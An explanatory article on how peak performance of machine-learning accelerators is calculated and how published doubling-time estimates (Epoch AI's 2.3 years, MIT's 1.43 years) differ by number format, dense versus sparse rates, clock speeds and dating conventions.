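# How fast peak machine-learning hardware performance has grown, and how reliable the doubling-time estimates are

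## What peak performance and doubling time mean

An accelerator is a chip that speeds up machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Its maker states its peak performance, which is the highest arithmetic rate the chip could reach in theory using a given number format. The unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Makers rate current chips in TFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) or PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s). Peak performance has grown roughly exponentially for nearly two decades, and researchers summarize that growth as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate.

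The best-known estimate, from the research group Epoch AI in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), is that peak performance doubles every 2.3 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, found a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's datacenter chips. NVIDIA's own comparisons, known as Huang's law, imply less than one year.

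### Matrix multiplication and the circuits that do it

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums. To compute one output of a layer, the chip multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the products. This is a dot product, and computing every output for a batch of inputs is a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes the multiply-add (a multiplication whose result is added to a running total) as the most frequent operation in modern neural networks. Fully connected layers and the convolutional layers common in image recognition break down into dot products.

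One of the guide's example layers takes 1,024 inputs, produces 4,096 outputs and processes a batch of 512 examples. Its matrix product has about 2.1 million output values, each of which needs 1,024 multiply-adds. The total is 2.1 billion multiply-adds, or 4.3 billion operations, since each multiply-add counts as two. A common next step, the ReLU function, replaces negative values with zero. It takes one operation per output value, or 2.1 million in all. The matrix product therefore takes about 2,000 times as many operations as the ReLU. This ratio equals twice the number of inputs, so it is higher in layers with more inputs.

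These output values don't depend on each other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) uses much of its area to run varied instructions quickly, one after another, while a GPU uses it for thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data. Del Sozzo and colleagues give this parallelism as the reason GPUs suit AI better than CPUs.

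NVIDIA's recent datacenter chips contain two kinds of arithmetic circuit. The vector units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, are general-purpose, and each performs one FP32 multiply-add per clock cycle. The matrix units, or tensor cores, do only matrix multiplication, but much faster. NVIDIA introduced them in 2017 with the V100, whose tensor cores could each multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in a single cycle. The result has 16 entries and each takes four multiply-adds, so a tensor core performed 64 multiply-adds per cycle, compared with one for a vector unit. Work that does not fit into matrix blocks, such as adding two arrays entry by entry, runs on the vector units.

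### Number formats

A number format fixes how many bits a number occupies and what each bit means. FP32, long the standard for graphics and machine learning, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The exponent sets the range of sizes the format can represent. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten digit bits. BF16 is also 16 bits long but keeps FP32's eight exponent bits, so it has fewer digit bits than FP16. FP8 and FP4 use eight and four bits. INT8 stores whole numbers in eight bits. Integer arithmetic is not floating-point, so makers quote its rate in TOP/s (10^12 operations per second) instead of TFLOP/s.

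Shorter formats are faster because their multipliers are smaller, so more fit into the same chip area, and because each number takes less memory to store and move. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Shorter formats also round more coarsely, which developers have learned to work around in much of training and in running finished models.

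### The peak-performance formula

Peak performance is a product of three design figures:

peak performance = number of units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, makes a convenient worked example because NVIDIA (2020) published every term. The chip has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which NVIDIA groups its arithmetic circuits. Each contains four tensor cores, each tensor core performs 256 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle, and the clock runs at 1.41 GHz. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so:

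108 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 × 10^9 = 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 312 TFLOP/s

That is the FP16 figure NVIDIA advertises. The same chip has 6,912 vector units for FP32, each performing one multiply-add per cycle. Its peak FP32 performance is therefore 6,912 × 2 × 1.41 × 10^9 = 19.5 TFLOP/s, which also matches the advertised figure.

A peak is therefore calculated rather than measured. The formula uses the boost clock, a speed that a chip holds only when power and temperature allow. The H100, NVIDIA's next datacenter flagship, shows how much the peak depends on this clock. NVIDIA (2022) announced it with 16,896 vector units and a preliminary FP32 peak of 60 TFLOP/s. Two weeks after detailing the chip, the company raised the peak to 67 TFLOP/s. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded*, the clock had gone from 1,775 MHz to at least 1,982 MHz. The formula reproduces both peaks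 with the same number of units. The rate a chip sustains on a real workload is its delivered performance, and delivered performance divided by peak is its utilisation.

Anyone can also run the formula backwards to check a published figure. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, one answer does this for a version of the V100. It divides the stated 112 TFLOP/s by the chip's 81,920 operations per cycle and arrives at 1,367 MHz, in line with the boost clock. For the H100's matrix units the same division gives about 1.83 GHz, somewhat below the clock behind the FP32 figure. With that value filled in, the formula separates the sources of growth over three generations:

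| Chip | Streaming multiprocessors | FP16 matrix operations per multiprocessor per cycle | Clock | Peak FP16, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 80 | 1,024 | 1.53 GHz | 125 TFLOP/s |
| A100 (2020) | 108 | 2,048 | 1.41 GHz | 312 TFLOP/s |
| H100 (2022) | 132 | 4,096 | 1.83 GHz | 989 TFLOP/s |

Designers have raised peak performance mainly by fitting more arithmetic into each clock cycle. From the V100 to the H100, the peak rose about 7.9-fold. A factor of 4 came from more arithmetic per multiprocessor, 1.65 from more multiprocessors and only 1.2 from a faster clock. Similarly, Epoch AI found no significant change in clock speed across machine-learning chips from 2010 to 2023.

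### One chip, several peaks

The table's last column gives the dense rate, which includes only operations the chip performs. Since the A100, NVIDIA's matrix units have also been able to skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four consecutive values in one input matrix are zero. The sparse rate includes the skipped operations, so it is twice the dense rate, but it applies only to networks pruned to fit this pattern.

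A single H100 has several peak rates, depending on the number format, the circuit and whether sparsity is used. In the table below, the FP32 rate and the sparse rates are NVIDIA's figures for the SXM version of the chip, and the dense matrix rates are half the sparse ones. The FP16 vector rate comes from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data. TF32 is an NVIDIA format that, despite its name, keeps only 19 bits.

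| Format | Unit | Dense rate | Sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Vector | 67 TFLOP/s | none |
| FP16 | Vector | about 130 TFLOP/s | none |
| TF32 | Matrix | about 495 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| FP16 or BF16 | Matrix | about 990 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| FP8 | Matrix | about 1,980 TFLOP/s | 3,958 TFLOP/s |
| INT8 | Matrix | about 1,980 TOP/s | 3,958 TOP/s |

The peak rate for dense FP16 on the matrix units is about 15 times the rate for FP32 on the vector units. The shorter format accounts for a factor of two, and the matrix circuits for the remaining seven or eight. The highest figure in the table is 59 times the lowest, a gap that would take more than 13 years to close at a doubling every 2.3 years. Even the smallest mix-up, entering a sparse rate in a series of dense ones, adds a false doubling. A doubling time therefore means little unless its source states the number format, the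 type of circuit and whether the rates are dense or sparse.

### Converting between growth rate and doubling time

Some authors report yearly growth and others a doubling time. If performance grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T. Setting this factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives both conversions:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

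The following table applies them to five rates that span the range in dispute. Apart from rounding, the 36% row matches Epoch AI's estimate and the 62% row matches the MIT estimate.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.8 years | 12-fold |
| 36% | 2.3 years | 22-fold |
| 43% | 1.9 years | 36-fold |
| 62% | 1.4 years | 124-fold |
| 138% | 0.8 years | about 5,800-fold |

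Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well when growth is a few per cent, but underestimates it at the much higher rates here. For 62% growth it gives 1.1 years instead of 1.4, and for 138% it gives 0.5 years instead of 0.8.

Dividing the time between two chips' releases by the number of doublings between their peaks gives a crude estimate of the doubling time. By the release dates in Epoch AI's data, the V100 and A100 are 2.9 years apart, and their dense FP16 peaks differ by a factor of 2.5, so the doubling time is 2.2 years. The A100 and H100 are 2.35 years apart and differ by a factor of 3.2, which gives 1.4 years. Comparing the V100 with the H100 gives 1.8 years. These estimates differ almost as much as the Epoch AI and MIT estimates do, even though they come from three chips made by one company and compared in one format.

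Researchers estimate the growth rate with a log-linear fit across many chips. They plot the logarithm of performance against release date, so that constant exponential growth appears as a straight line, and measure the slope of the fitted line. Some fit the line to every chip released, while others fit it only to the frontier, meaning the best chips available at each date.

### Why forecasters want the number

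Training compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, is the number of chips multiplied by the peak performance of each chip, their utilisation and the length of the training run. Forecasting it requires an assumption about each of these factors. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and attributes this growth to more chips, longer runs and better processors.

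An earlier analysis by Epoch AI measured the contributions separately. It covered 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the peak performance of the chips 1.41×, while training compute grew about 4.2×. The three factors multiply to 3.6× because developers disclose different details for different models. For the models with all three on record, the product grew about 4.3×. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, longer runs for a third and more chips for two fifths. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had estimates and Epoch AI left it out.

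The 1.41× growth rate reflects the chips developers trained on, in the number formats they used or most likely used. It is not quite a trend in chip design, because it also depends on when developers bought new hardware and switched to shorter formats. The rate rises to 1.6× if 2017 is included.

Chip performance will matter more if training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI expects that this could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, unless developers compensate by using more chips. The number of extra chips they would need depends on how fast chip performance improves. Over five years, peak performance per chip grows 4.7-fold at 36% a year and 11-fold at 62% a year. At equal utilisation and run length, a developer would need 2.4 times as many chips in the slower case for the same amount of training compute.

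## How the 2.3-year estimate was made and revised

Epoch AI first published its 2.3-year doubling time in November 2023, in *Trends in machine learning hardware* by Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos. That estimate was for FP32 arithmetic on vector units. Epoch AI's current page also gives 2.3 years, but for 16-bit arithmetic and a much larger set of chips. Between these publications, Epoch AI published growth rates ranging from 20% to 43% a year.

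### Estimates before 2023

Su and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the peak performance of GPUs had doubled every 2.4 years since 2006. In 2019, *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, by Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, compiled the specifications of 4,031 processors that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had released since 2000, including 1,929 GPUs. The paper studied whether transistor counts were still growing exponentially, and did not estimate a doubling time for peak performance. Its closest result was that FLOP/s per watt doubled every three to four years. Peak performance rose faster because the power ratings of flagship GPUs also increased, from about 150 watts to about 300.

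Sun and colleagues recorded each chip's base clock instead of the boost clock that NVIDIA uses to calculate its advertised peaks. This lowers every peak, but it changes the growth rate only if the gap between the two clocks widens or narrows over the years.

Most other early work measured performance per dollar, and the results varied widely. Bergal (2019) found a doubling time of 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 years for FP16 and 1.8 years for FP16 multiply-adds fused into one instruction. The estimates differed by more than a factor of two depending on the arithmetic used, although the 1.8-year figure was based on only nine data points.

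In 2022 Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, also at Epoch AI, assembled a larger sample. They combined 413 GPUs from the data of Sun and colleagues with 223 from another collection, by the Median Group. They removed duplicates and everything released before 2006, since those chips predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. This left 470 GPUs released up to 2021. Their main subject was again performance per dollar, so they kept only chips with a known price, but they also fitted trends to peak performance alone:

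| Chips | Number | Format | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | FP32 | 2.31 years | 2.14 to 2.51 |
| GPUs common in machine-learning research | 26 | FP32 | 2.00 years | 1.69 to 2.43 |
| Top GPU of each month | 57 | FP32 | 2.69 years | 2.40 to 3.30 |
| GPUs with an FP16 rate | 91 | FP16 | 2.91 years | 1.94 to 5.83 |

To check that the price requirement had not distorted the result, the researchers also looked at 1,848 GPUs with a known peak performance, whether or not they had a price. The trend was almost the same.

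The faster trend for machine-learning GPUs could mean that chips suited to machine learning improved faster than others, or that laboratories started buying better chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought the change in purchasing explained at least part of the difference, and they trusted the estimate for all GPUs more. The FP16 estimate is too uncertain to show whether performance grew at different rates in different formats, because its interval runs from 13% to 43% growth a year.

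### The 2023 study

Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos compiled two datasets for the 2023 study. One contains 47 accelerators, including GPUs and Google's TPUs, that were released from 2010 to 2023 and commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments. The other builds on the collection of Sun and colleagues and contains 1,948 general GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Few of these GPUs were used to train a notable model, so the second dataset shows how GPUs improved as a whole.

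Epoch AI took the peak performance of each machine-learning chip from its maker's specification sheet, using dense rates throughout. A log-linear fit to the FP32 performance of 45 of the 47 chips gave a doubling time of 2.3 years, equivalent to a tenfold increase every 7.7 years or growth of about 35% a year.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the same chips. The middle 90% of the doubling times ranged from 2.1 to 2.6 years, equivalent to annual growth of 39% to 31%. Over a decade, performance would grow 27-fold at the fast end of this range and 14-fold at the slow end.

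The general GPUs improved at almost the same rate, but the typical machine-learning chip was faster than the typical GPU of its time. Epoch AI's explanation is that machine-learning researchers pick the most powerful hardware available and that chip makers have begun to design high-end datacenter chips for them. The similar growth rates suggest that the FP32 result does not depend on the choice of dataset. The gap between the two rates is also much smaller than in 2022, when the 26 machine-learning GPUs had a doubling time of 2.0 years.

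FP32 performance on vector units is a poor measure of what recent chips can do for machine learning. The chip with the highest FP32 peak in the 2023 study was NVIDIA's L40, a datacenter GPU built on a design for desktops and workstations. It reaches about 90 TFLOP/s, compared with 67 TFLOP/s for the H100. But on matrix units, the L40 is less than a fifth as fast as the H100, at 180 TFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's chip data.

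The researchers knew that matrix units had increased performance, but they had too little data to estimate a trend for them. Only seven chips in their dataset had a matrix-unit rate for 32-bit arithmetic, eight for FP16 and ten for INT8. The summary table gives a doubling time for FP32 but lists "NA" for these three formats. The 2.3-year estimate therefore leaves out the largest single source of improvement in the period it covers.

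### The gain from lower precision

Epoch AI reported this improvement separately, as a ratio. For each chip that supported a faster format, the researchers divided its peak performance in that format by its FP32 peak. They left out chips whose shorter formats ran no faster than their longer ones, because those chips lacked dedicated support for the shorter formats. The average ratios were about 5 for TF32, 8 for FP16 and 13 for INT8, all on matrix units. The H100's ratios were higher, at about 7, 15 and 30.

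The study's summary rounds the FP16 ratio to "roughly 10x", while its conclusion gives 8 and describes the estimate as very speculative. At a doubling every 2.3 years, FP32 performance would take nearly seven years to grow by a factor of 8.

Separating the trend from the ratio makes sense if a change of format is a single jump. A developer moves from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units once, gains a factor of 8, and afterwards depends on the underlying trend again. But this works only if the ratio stays the same from one chip to the next, and in NVIDIA's flagships it has not. The following figures come from Epoch AI's current chip data, with the V100 and A100 peaks taken from NVIDIA's more precise specifications:

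| Chip | FP32, vector | FP16, matrix, dense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 TFLOP/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s | 15 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 80 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 31 |

The ratio of matrix performance to FP32 vector performance roughly quadrupled over eight years. Matrix units gave a large gain when they first appeared, and then kept improving faster than vector units. Projecting FP32 performance with a 2.3-year doubling time and multiplying by 8 will therefore underestimate the matrix performance of recent chips.

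The difference is large even over a single upgrade. NVIDIA's P100, from April 2016, has no matrix units and an FP32 peak of about 11 TFLOP/s. From the P100 to the H100, peak FP32 performance doubled roughly every two and a half years, close to the published trend. A developer who moved from FP32 on the P100 to 16-bit matrix arithmetic on the H100 gained a factor of about 90 in peak performance over six and a half years, or one doubling a year.

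### Later figures from Epoch AI

In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard still gave the 2023 estimate of 2.3 years, based on the same 47 accelerators. That October, Epoch AI released the database *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024), which has since replaced the 2023 study as the source of the organisation's hardware trends.

When Epoch AI introduced the database, which then covered over 100 accelerators, it wrote that the raw number of operations per second had grown by "around 20% per year". It counted matrix units and shorter number formats as further improvements. It did not specify which number format the 20% referred to or give an interval. Growth of 20% a year means a doubling every 3.8 years, far slower than the slow end of the 2023 range. If the figure refers to FP32, as the separate mention of matrix units and shorter formats suggests, it contradicts the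 2023 study.

A faster estimate reached a wide audience in 2025 through the AI Index, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* states in its chapter highlights that 16-bit performance has grown 43% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. The highlights attribute this only to "new research", but the hardware section of the same chapter names Epoch AI as the source and gives the period as 2008 to 2024. Citing both the AI Index and Epoch AI therefore counts one estimate twice.

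The period given for the 43% figure is also doubtful. In the data Epoch AI publishes with its chart, the first chips with an FP16 rate are versions of the P100 from April 2016, and only the FP32 series goes back to 2008. Either Epoch AI used FP32 rates for the earlier years, as the MIT researchers later did in their study, or the 43% describes about eight years of chips and Stanford HAI applied it to the whole period of the chart. The second explanation seems more likely, because the chart beside the statement runs from 2008 to 2024 and plots each format separately.

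A second chart in the same chapter implies a still faster trend. It shows the peak performance of four NVIDIA chips, which rises 53-fold from 18.7 TFLOP/s for the P100 to 989 TFLOP/s for the H100. By Epoch AI's release dates, that is a doubling every 1.1 years, little more than half the doubling time given in the text. The P100's figure is for vector units and the other three are for matrix units, so the rise includes a one-time jump between the two kinds of circuit.

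The 16-bit growth figure has since come down from 43% to 36% a year. Robi Rahman gives the new figure in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, the page that Epoch AI now maintains on the subject. Rahman adds that "a similar trend exists in 32-bit performance" and attributes additional improvements to matrix units and optimised formats, but gives neither an uncertainty range nor a reason for the change.

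The rates described as "similar" differ considerably. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who consulted the database in January 2026, list Epoch AI's rates as 36% for 16-bit arithmetic and 28% for 32-bit. The MIT researchers' own rates are 62% and 51%, but their 32-bit series switches to TF32 on matrix units once chips support it. The gap between 28% and 51% is therefore partly due to comparing two kinds of circuit, and the two figures don't contradict each other.

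Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints Epoch AI's chart, extended to 2025, and describes the growth in peak performance as exponential, but it gives no rate or doubling time, so it does not settle which rate is right. The 3.3× annual growth in the same section is for the world's total AI computing capacity, which includes the rising number of chips as well as their speed.

The following table compares Epoch AI's estimates. The doubling time for 2024, the 28% row and all the ten-year growth figures come from the conversion formula.

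| Published or quoted | Chips in the dataset | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 470 GPUs | FP32 | 35% | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| 2023 | 47 accelerators | FP32 | 35% | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| 2024, database announcement | over 100 accelerators | not stated | about 20% | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| 2025, in the AI Index | not stated | 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 years | 36-fold |
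| 2026, quoted by Del Sozzo and colleagues | about 170 accelerators | FP32 | 28% | 2.8 years | 12-fold |
| 2026, current page | over 180 accelerators | 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years | 22-fold |

Epoch AI's 2023 study and its current page both give a headline doubling time of 2.3 years, but the 2023 figure is for FP32 performance on vector units and the current one is for 16-bit performance. The FP32 estimate has since lengthened from 2.3 to 2.8 years, so 2.8 is the current figure to compare with the original. The 16-bit estimate has lengthened from 1.9 to 2.3 years, and its match with the old headline figure is a coincidence.

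Three of the four later figures also lie outside the 2023 range of 2.1 to 2.6 years. Of these, the 2.8-year figure is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. The other two are not direct tests of the study, since the 1.9-year figure is for another format and the 3.8-year figure is for an unnamed one. The bootstrap range measured how much the estimate depended on which 45 chips were in the dataset. The rule for which chips belong in the dataset and the way makers design chips have both changed since then, and the range could not account for either change.

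### Why the FP32 trend slowed

In 2023, a chip qualified for the dataset if researchers had commonly used it in notable experiments. Epoch AI now also includes chips it has not matched to any notable model if their description, number formats or product family make clear that they are made for machine learning. This change and new releases have expanded the dataset from 47 accelerators to more than 180. Epoch AI last updated it on November 19, 2026.

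Some of the recent additions have very low FP32 peaks because their designers put almost all the arithmetic into matrix units. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's MTIA v2, from April 2024, reaches 180 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic but only 2.8 TFLOP/s in FP32, about a quarter of the P100's FP32 peak eight years earlier. Intel's Gaudi 3, from the same year, reaches 1,700 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 14 TFLOP/s in FP32. Because these chips are at the recent end of the data, they make the FP32 line flatter, even though they are much faster than older chips at the work they were built for.

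NVIDIA's flagships have moved in the same direction. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, almost three years later, the FP32 peak rose from 67 to 80 TFLOP/s. At that pace, it would take more than eleven years to double. Over the same interval, the dense 16-bit peak of the matrix units rose 2.5-fold, a doubling every 2.2 years. AMD's MI300X, by contrast, has 3.3 times the FP32 peak of the MI250X from two years before. The MI300X dates from December 2023. But NVIDIA accounts for more entries in the FP32 series than any other maker, so its designs strongly affect the fitted line.

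The lower FP32 rate is therefore compatible with steady or even faster progress in machine-learning hardware. Chip makers no longer treat FP32 performance on vector units as the main measure of an AI chip, so a trend fitted to it increasingly reflects how much of each chip they still devote to other work.

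## Reading datasheet numbers

A researcher adding a chip to a trend in 16-bit performance needs the dense rate of a single accelerator's matrix units and the date customers could first use the chip. Makers publish that rate among many others. AMD lists three FP16 rates for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026: 315 TFLOP/s on the vector units, about 5,000 on the matrix units, and 10,100 on the matrix units with sparsity. All three are correct, though the highest is 32 times the lowest.

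### Dense or sparse

NVIDIA has often printed only the sparse rate of its matrix units. Its current H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP16 on the tensor cores, with an asterisk. The footnote in the H100 datasheet reads: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The asterisk does not apply to the FP64 rates or to FP32 on the vector units, so halving those rates would be wrong.

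Halving a sparse rate doesn't always give the dense rate. Rubin, NVIDIA's new datacenter GPU for 2026, has a headline rate of 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4, the company's four-bit format. NVIDIA marks this figure as sparse in its specification table and lists a dense rate of 35 PFLOP/s, so the ratio is 1.43 instead of 2. The 16-bit rate in the same table, 4 PFLOP/s, is already dense. Halving it would give 2 PFLOP/s, which is lower than the older Blackwell Ultra's 2.5 PFLOP/s.

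Press tables sometimes don't say whether a figure assumes sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* lists the MI355X at 5 PFLOP/s in FP16 without mentioning sparsity. Its later article, *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, lists the same chip at 2.5 PFLOP/s and its successor, the MI455X, at 5.03 PFLOP/s. Comparing the first article's figure for the MI355X with the second's for the MI455X would show almost no progress between generations, even though the dense rate doubled.

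### Vector or matrix unit

NVIDIA writes "Tensor Core" beside every matrix rate on the H100 page, so "FP32" without that label is a vector rate. The Rubin table has no such labels, and it lists a matrix rate of 4 PFLOP/s for FP16 in the same column as a vector rate of 130 TFLOP/s for FP32.

Dividing an unlabelled FP16 rate by the chip's FP32 vector rate usually shows whether the FP16 figure is for the vector or matrix units. Vector units typically run FP16 at one, two or four times the FP32 vector rate, while the matrix units of datacenter flagships run it at eight or more times that rate (31 times for Rubin). The test is less reliable for chips built on graphics designs. For example, the matrix units in NVIDIA's L40 are only about twice as fast as its vector units.

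Ratios between formats also help reveal copying errors. The reseller PNY distributes an edition of NVIDIA's H100 PCIe datasheet that lists tensor-core rates of 51 TFLOP/s for TF32 and 1,513 TFLOP/s for FP16. On the A100, the H100 and Rubin, the TF32 matrix rate is half the FP16 rate, so the TF32 figure here should be about 756 TFLOP/s, as it is in another edition of the datasheet from NVIDIA. The 51 matches the FP32 vector rate one row above, which suggests it was copied from there.

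### The clock behind the peak

A stated peak assumes that the chip runs at its maximum (boost) clock. This can be checked for the MI455X because AMD publishes its clock, 2,400 MHz, and its number of processor blocks, 256. Dividing each peak by these two numbers gives 512 operations per block per cycle for FP32 on the vector units, about 8,192 for FP16 on the matrix units and about 65,536 for FP4. These are powers of two, as expected from the layout of arithmetic circuits, so AMD evidently calculated its peaks at the maximum clock.

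A chip's calculated peak performance can be much lower at its default speed, the base clock, than at its boost clock. In its guide to the hardware dataset, Epoch AI lists a base clock of 1,095 MHz and a boost clock of 1,410 MHz for the A100. At the base clock, the A100's dense FP16 peak would be 242 TFLOP/s instead of 312, which is 22% lower. Using base clocks for some chips in a series and boost clocks for others therefore creates false gains or losses.

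Some chips have more than one boost clock. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 generation has a separate boost clock for tensor-core operations in every format except FP64. This explains why the H100's matrix peak implies a slower clock than its FP32 peak.

### Versions of one chip

NVIDIA sells the H100 in several form factors. SXM modules attach to NVIDIA's own server boards, while PCIe and NVL cards fit standard expansion slots and must run on less power. The dense rates below are half the sparse rates in NVIDIA's datasheets.

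| H100 version | Power limit | Peak FP16, matrix, dense |
|---|---|---|
| SXM | up to 700 W | 990 TFLOP/s |
| NVL | 350 to 400 W | 835 TFLOP/s |
| PCIe | 300 to 350 W | 757 TFLOP/s |

The versions also differ in how many vector units are switched on. The full chip design has 18,432, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found only 16,896 or 14,592 in the products, depending on the form factor. NVIDIA leaves some units spare so that it can sell chips with manufacturing defects. A peak calculated from the full design would be 9% higher than that of the fastest H100 on sale.

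The growth rate depends on which version of each chip is compared. The A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s in both its SXM and PCIe versions, but by Epoch AI's dates, the doubling time from the A100 to the H100 is 1.4 years for SXM and 1.8 years for PCIe. Either comparison is valid, but a series should not switch between them.

A product name can also refer to more than one card. An older NVIDIA datasheet listed 3,958 TFLOP/s of sparse FP16 for the H100 NVL, exactly twice the SXM rate, while the current page lists 1,671. The older figure apparently covered two linked cards, and the current one covers a single card. NVIDIA publishes Rubin's rates for one GPU, a pair, a rack of 72 and a 100-megawatt site with 40,000.

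### Which date to use

Makers announce chips months before customers can use them. Epoch AI defines the release date as the first day someone could rent the hardware, use it for machine learning or buy it, not counting pre-orders. This definition is the most useful for forecasting training compute, as long as it is used for every chip.

Mixing different kinds of dates can greatly distort a doubling time, as NVIDIA's Rubin shows. NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, with systems due in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Its dense 16-bit rate is 1.6 times that of Blackwell Ultra, which Epoch AI dates to August 2025. That implies a doubling every seven months if Rubin is dated to its launch, or every 16 to 24 months if it is dated to the second half of 2026.

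Specifications can also change before a chip ships. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built* reported a preview figure of 200 TFLOP/s for AMD's MI430X. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* reported 288 TFLOP/s at launch, 44% higher. AMD describes its performance estimates as engineering projections and expects the chip to be available in 2027, so until then it belongs in forecasts rather than historical trends.

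Revisions can also lower a listed rate. The H100's listed FP32 peak rose after the announcement, but the sparse FP16 rate of its PCIe version fell from 1,600 TFLOP/s in an early NVIDIA datasheet to 1,513. Copies of the early datasheet remain online, so the document's date matters as well as the chip's.

### Values that researchers have to infer

NVIDIA used to publish detailed documents on each generation of chips, but Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the public documentation for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra is less complete and concentrates on AI performance, so they inferred some values. Where NVIDIA did not state how many operations a tensor core performs per cycle, they calculated it from the number of units and the clock speed. They derived the features of the B100, B200 and B300 from the specifications of HGX systems, which connect several GPUs.

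Dividing a system's rate by its number of GPUs gives a reliable per-GPU rate if the chips are identical and the maker has not rounded much. Inferring a chip's rate in one number format from its rate in another is riskier. For Google's newest TPUs, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only FP4 peaks: 12.6 PFLOP/s for the TPU 8t, designed for training, and 10.1 for the TPU 8i, designed for running models. If the rate doubled each time the number of bits was halved, the TPU 8t would reach 3.15 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The same calculation gives 8.75 PFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for the MI455X, about twice their stated 16-bit rates of 4 and 5. The TPU estimate could be equally far off, so a 16-bit series should leave the chip out or mark its value as inferred.

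### Compression and emulation in the 2026 headline rates

NVIDIA's description of Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s has changed. In a technical article on the platform, NVIDIA labelled the figure "Transformer Engine compute" and attributed it to "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression". SiliconANGLE (2026) took that phrase to mean ordinary data compression, which leaves the chip with fewer bits to process. NVIDIA's current specifications list the rate as sparse.

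NVIDIA gave more detail at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the hardware skips near-zero values in the layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models. The skipping follows the same two-in-four pattern as on earlier chips, and developers can turn it on when running a finished model. NVIDIA says most models need no changes or fine-tuning, which would make this sparse rate easier to reach than the H100's. But the 50 PFLOP/s is still a sparse rate, and skipping values that aren't exactly zero can alter the output slightly.

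The difference between Rubin's sparse and dense rates affects comparisons with other chips. NVIDIA's claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell for inference compares Rubin's sparse 50 PFLOP/s with Blackwell's 10 PFLOP/s. With Rubin's dense rate of 35 PFLOP/s, the improvement is 3.5-fold. AMD uses the dense rate in a marketing document for the MI455X, where it claims a lead of up to 1.15× over Rubin in four-bit arithmetic. This matches the MI455X's 40.3 PFLOP/s divided by 35. Against Rubin's sparse rate, the MI455X would be 19% slower.

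Rubin's highest FP32 and FP64 rates come from emulation, which NVIDIA describes as splitting the input values into parts and multiplying these on the fast low-precision tensor cores. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and a BF16 number has eight, so three BF16 numbers can hold the digits of one FP32 number, and multiplying two FP32 numbers takes up to nine BF16 multiplications. If it takes nine, Rubin's 4,000 TFLOP/s of BF16 would yield about 440 TFLOP/s of FP32, close to the 400 that NVIDIA states.

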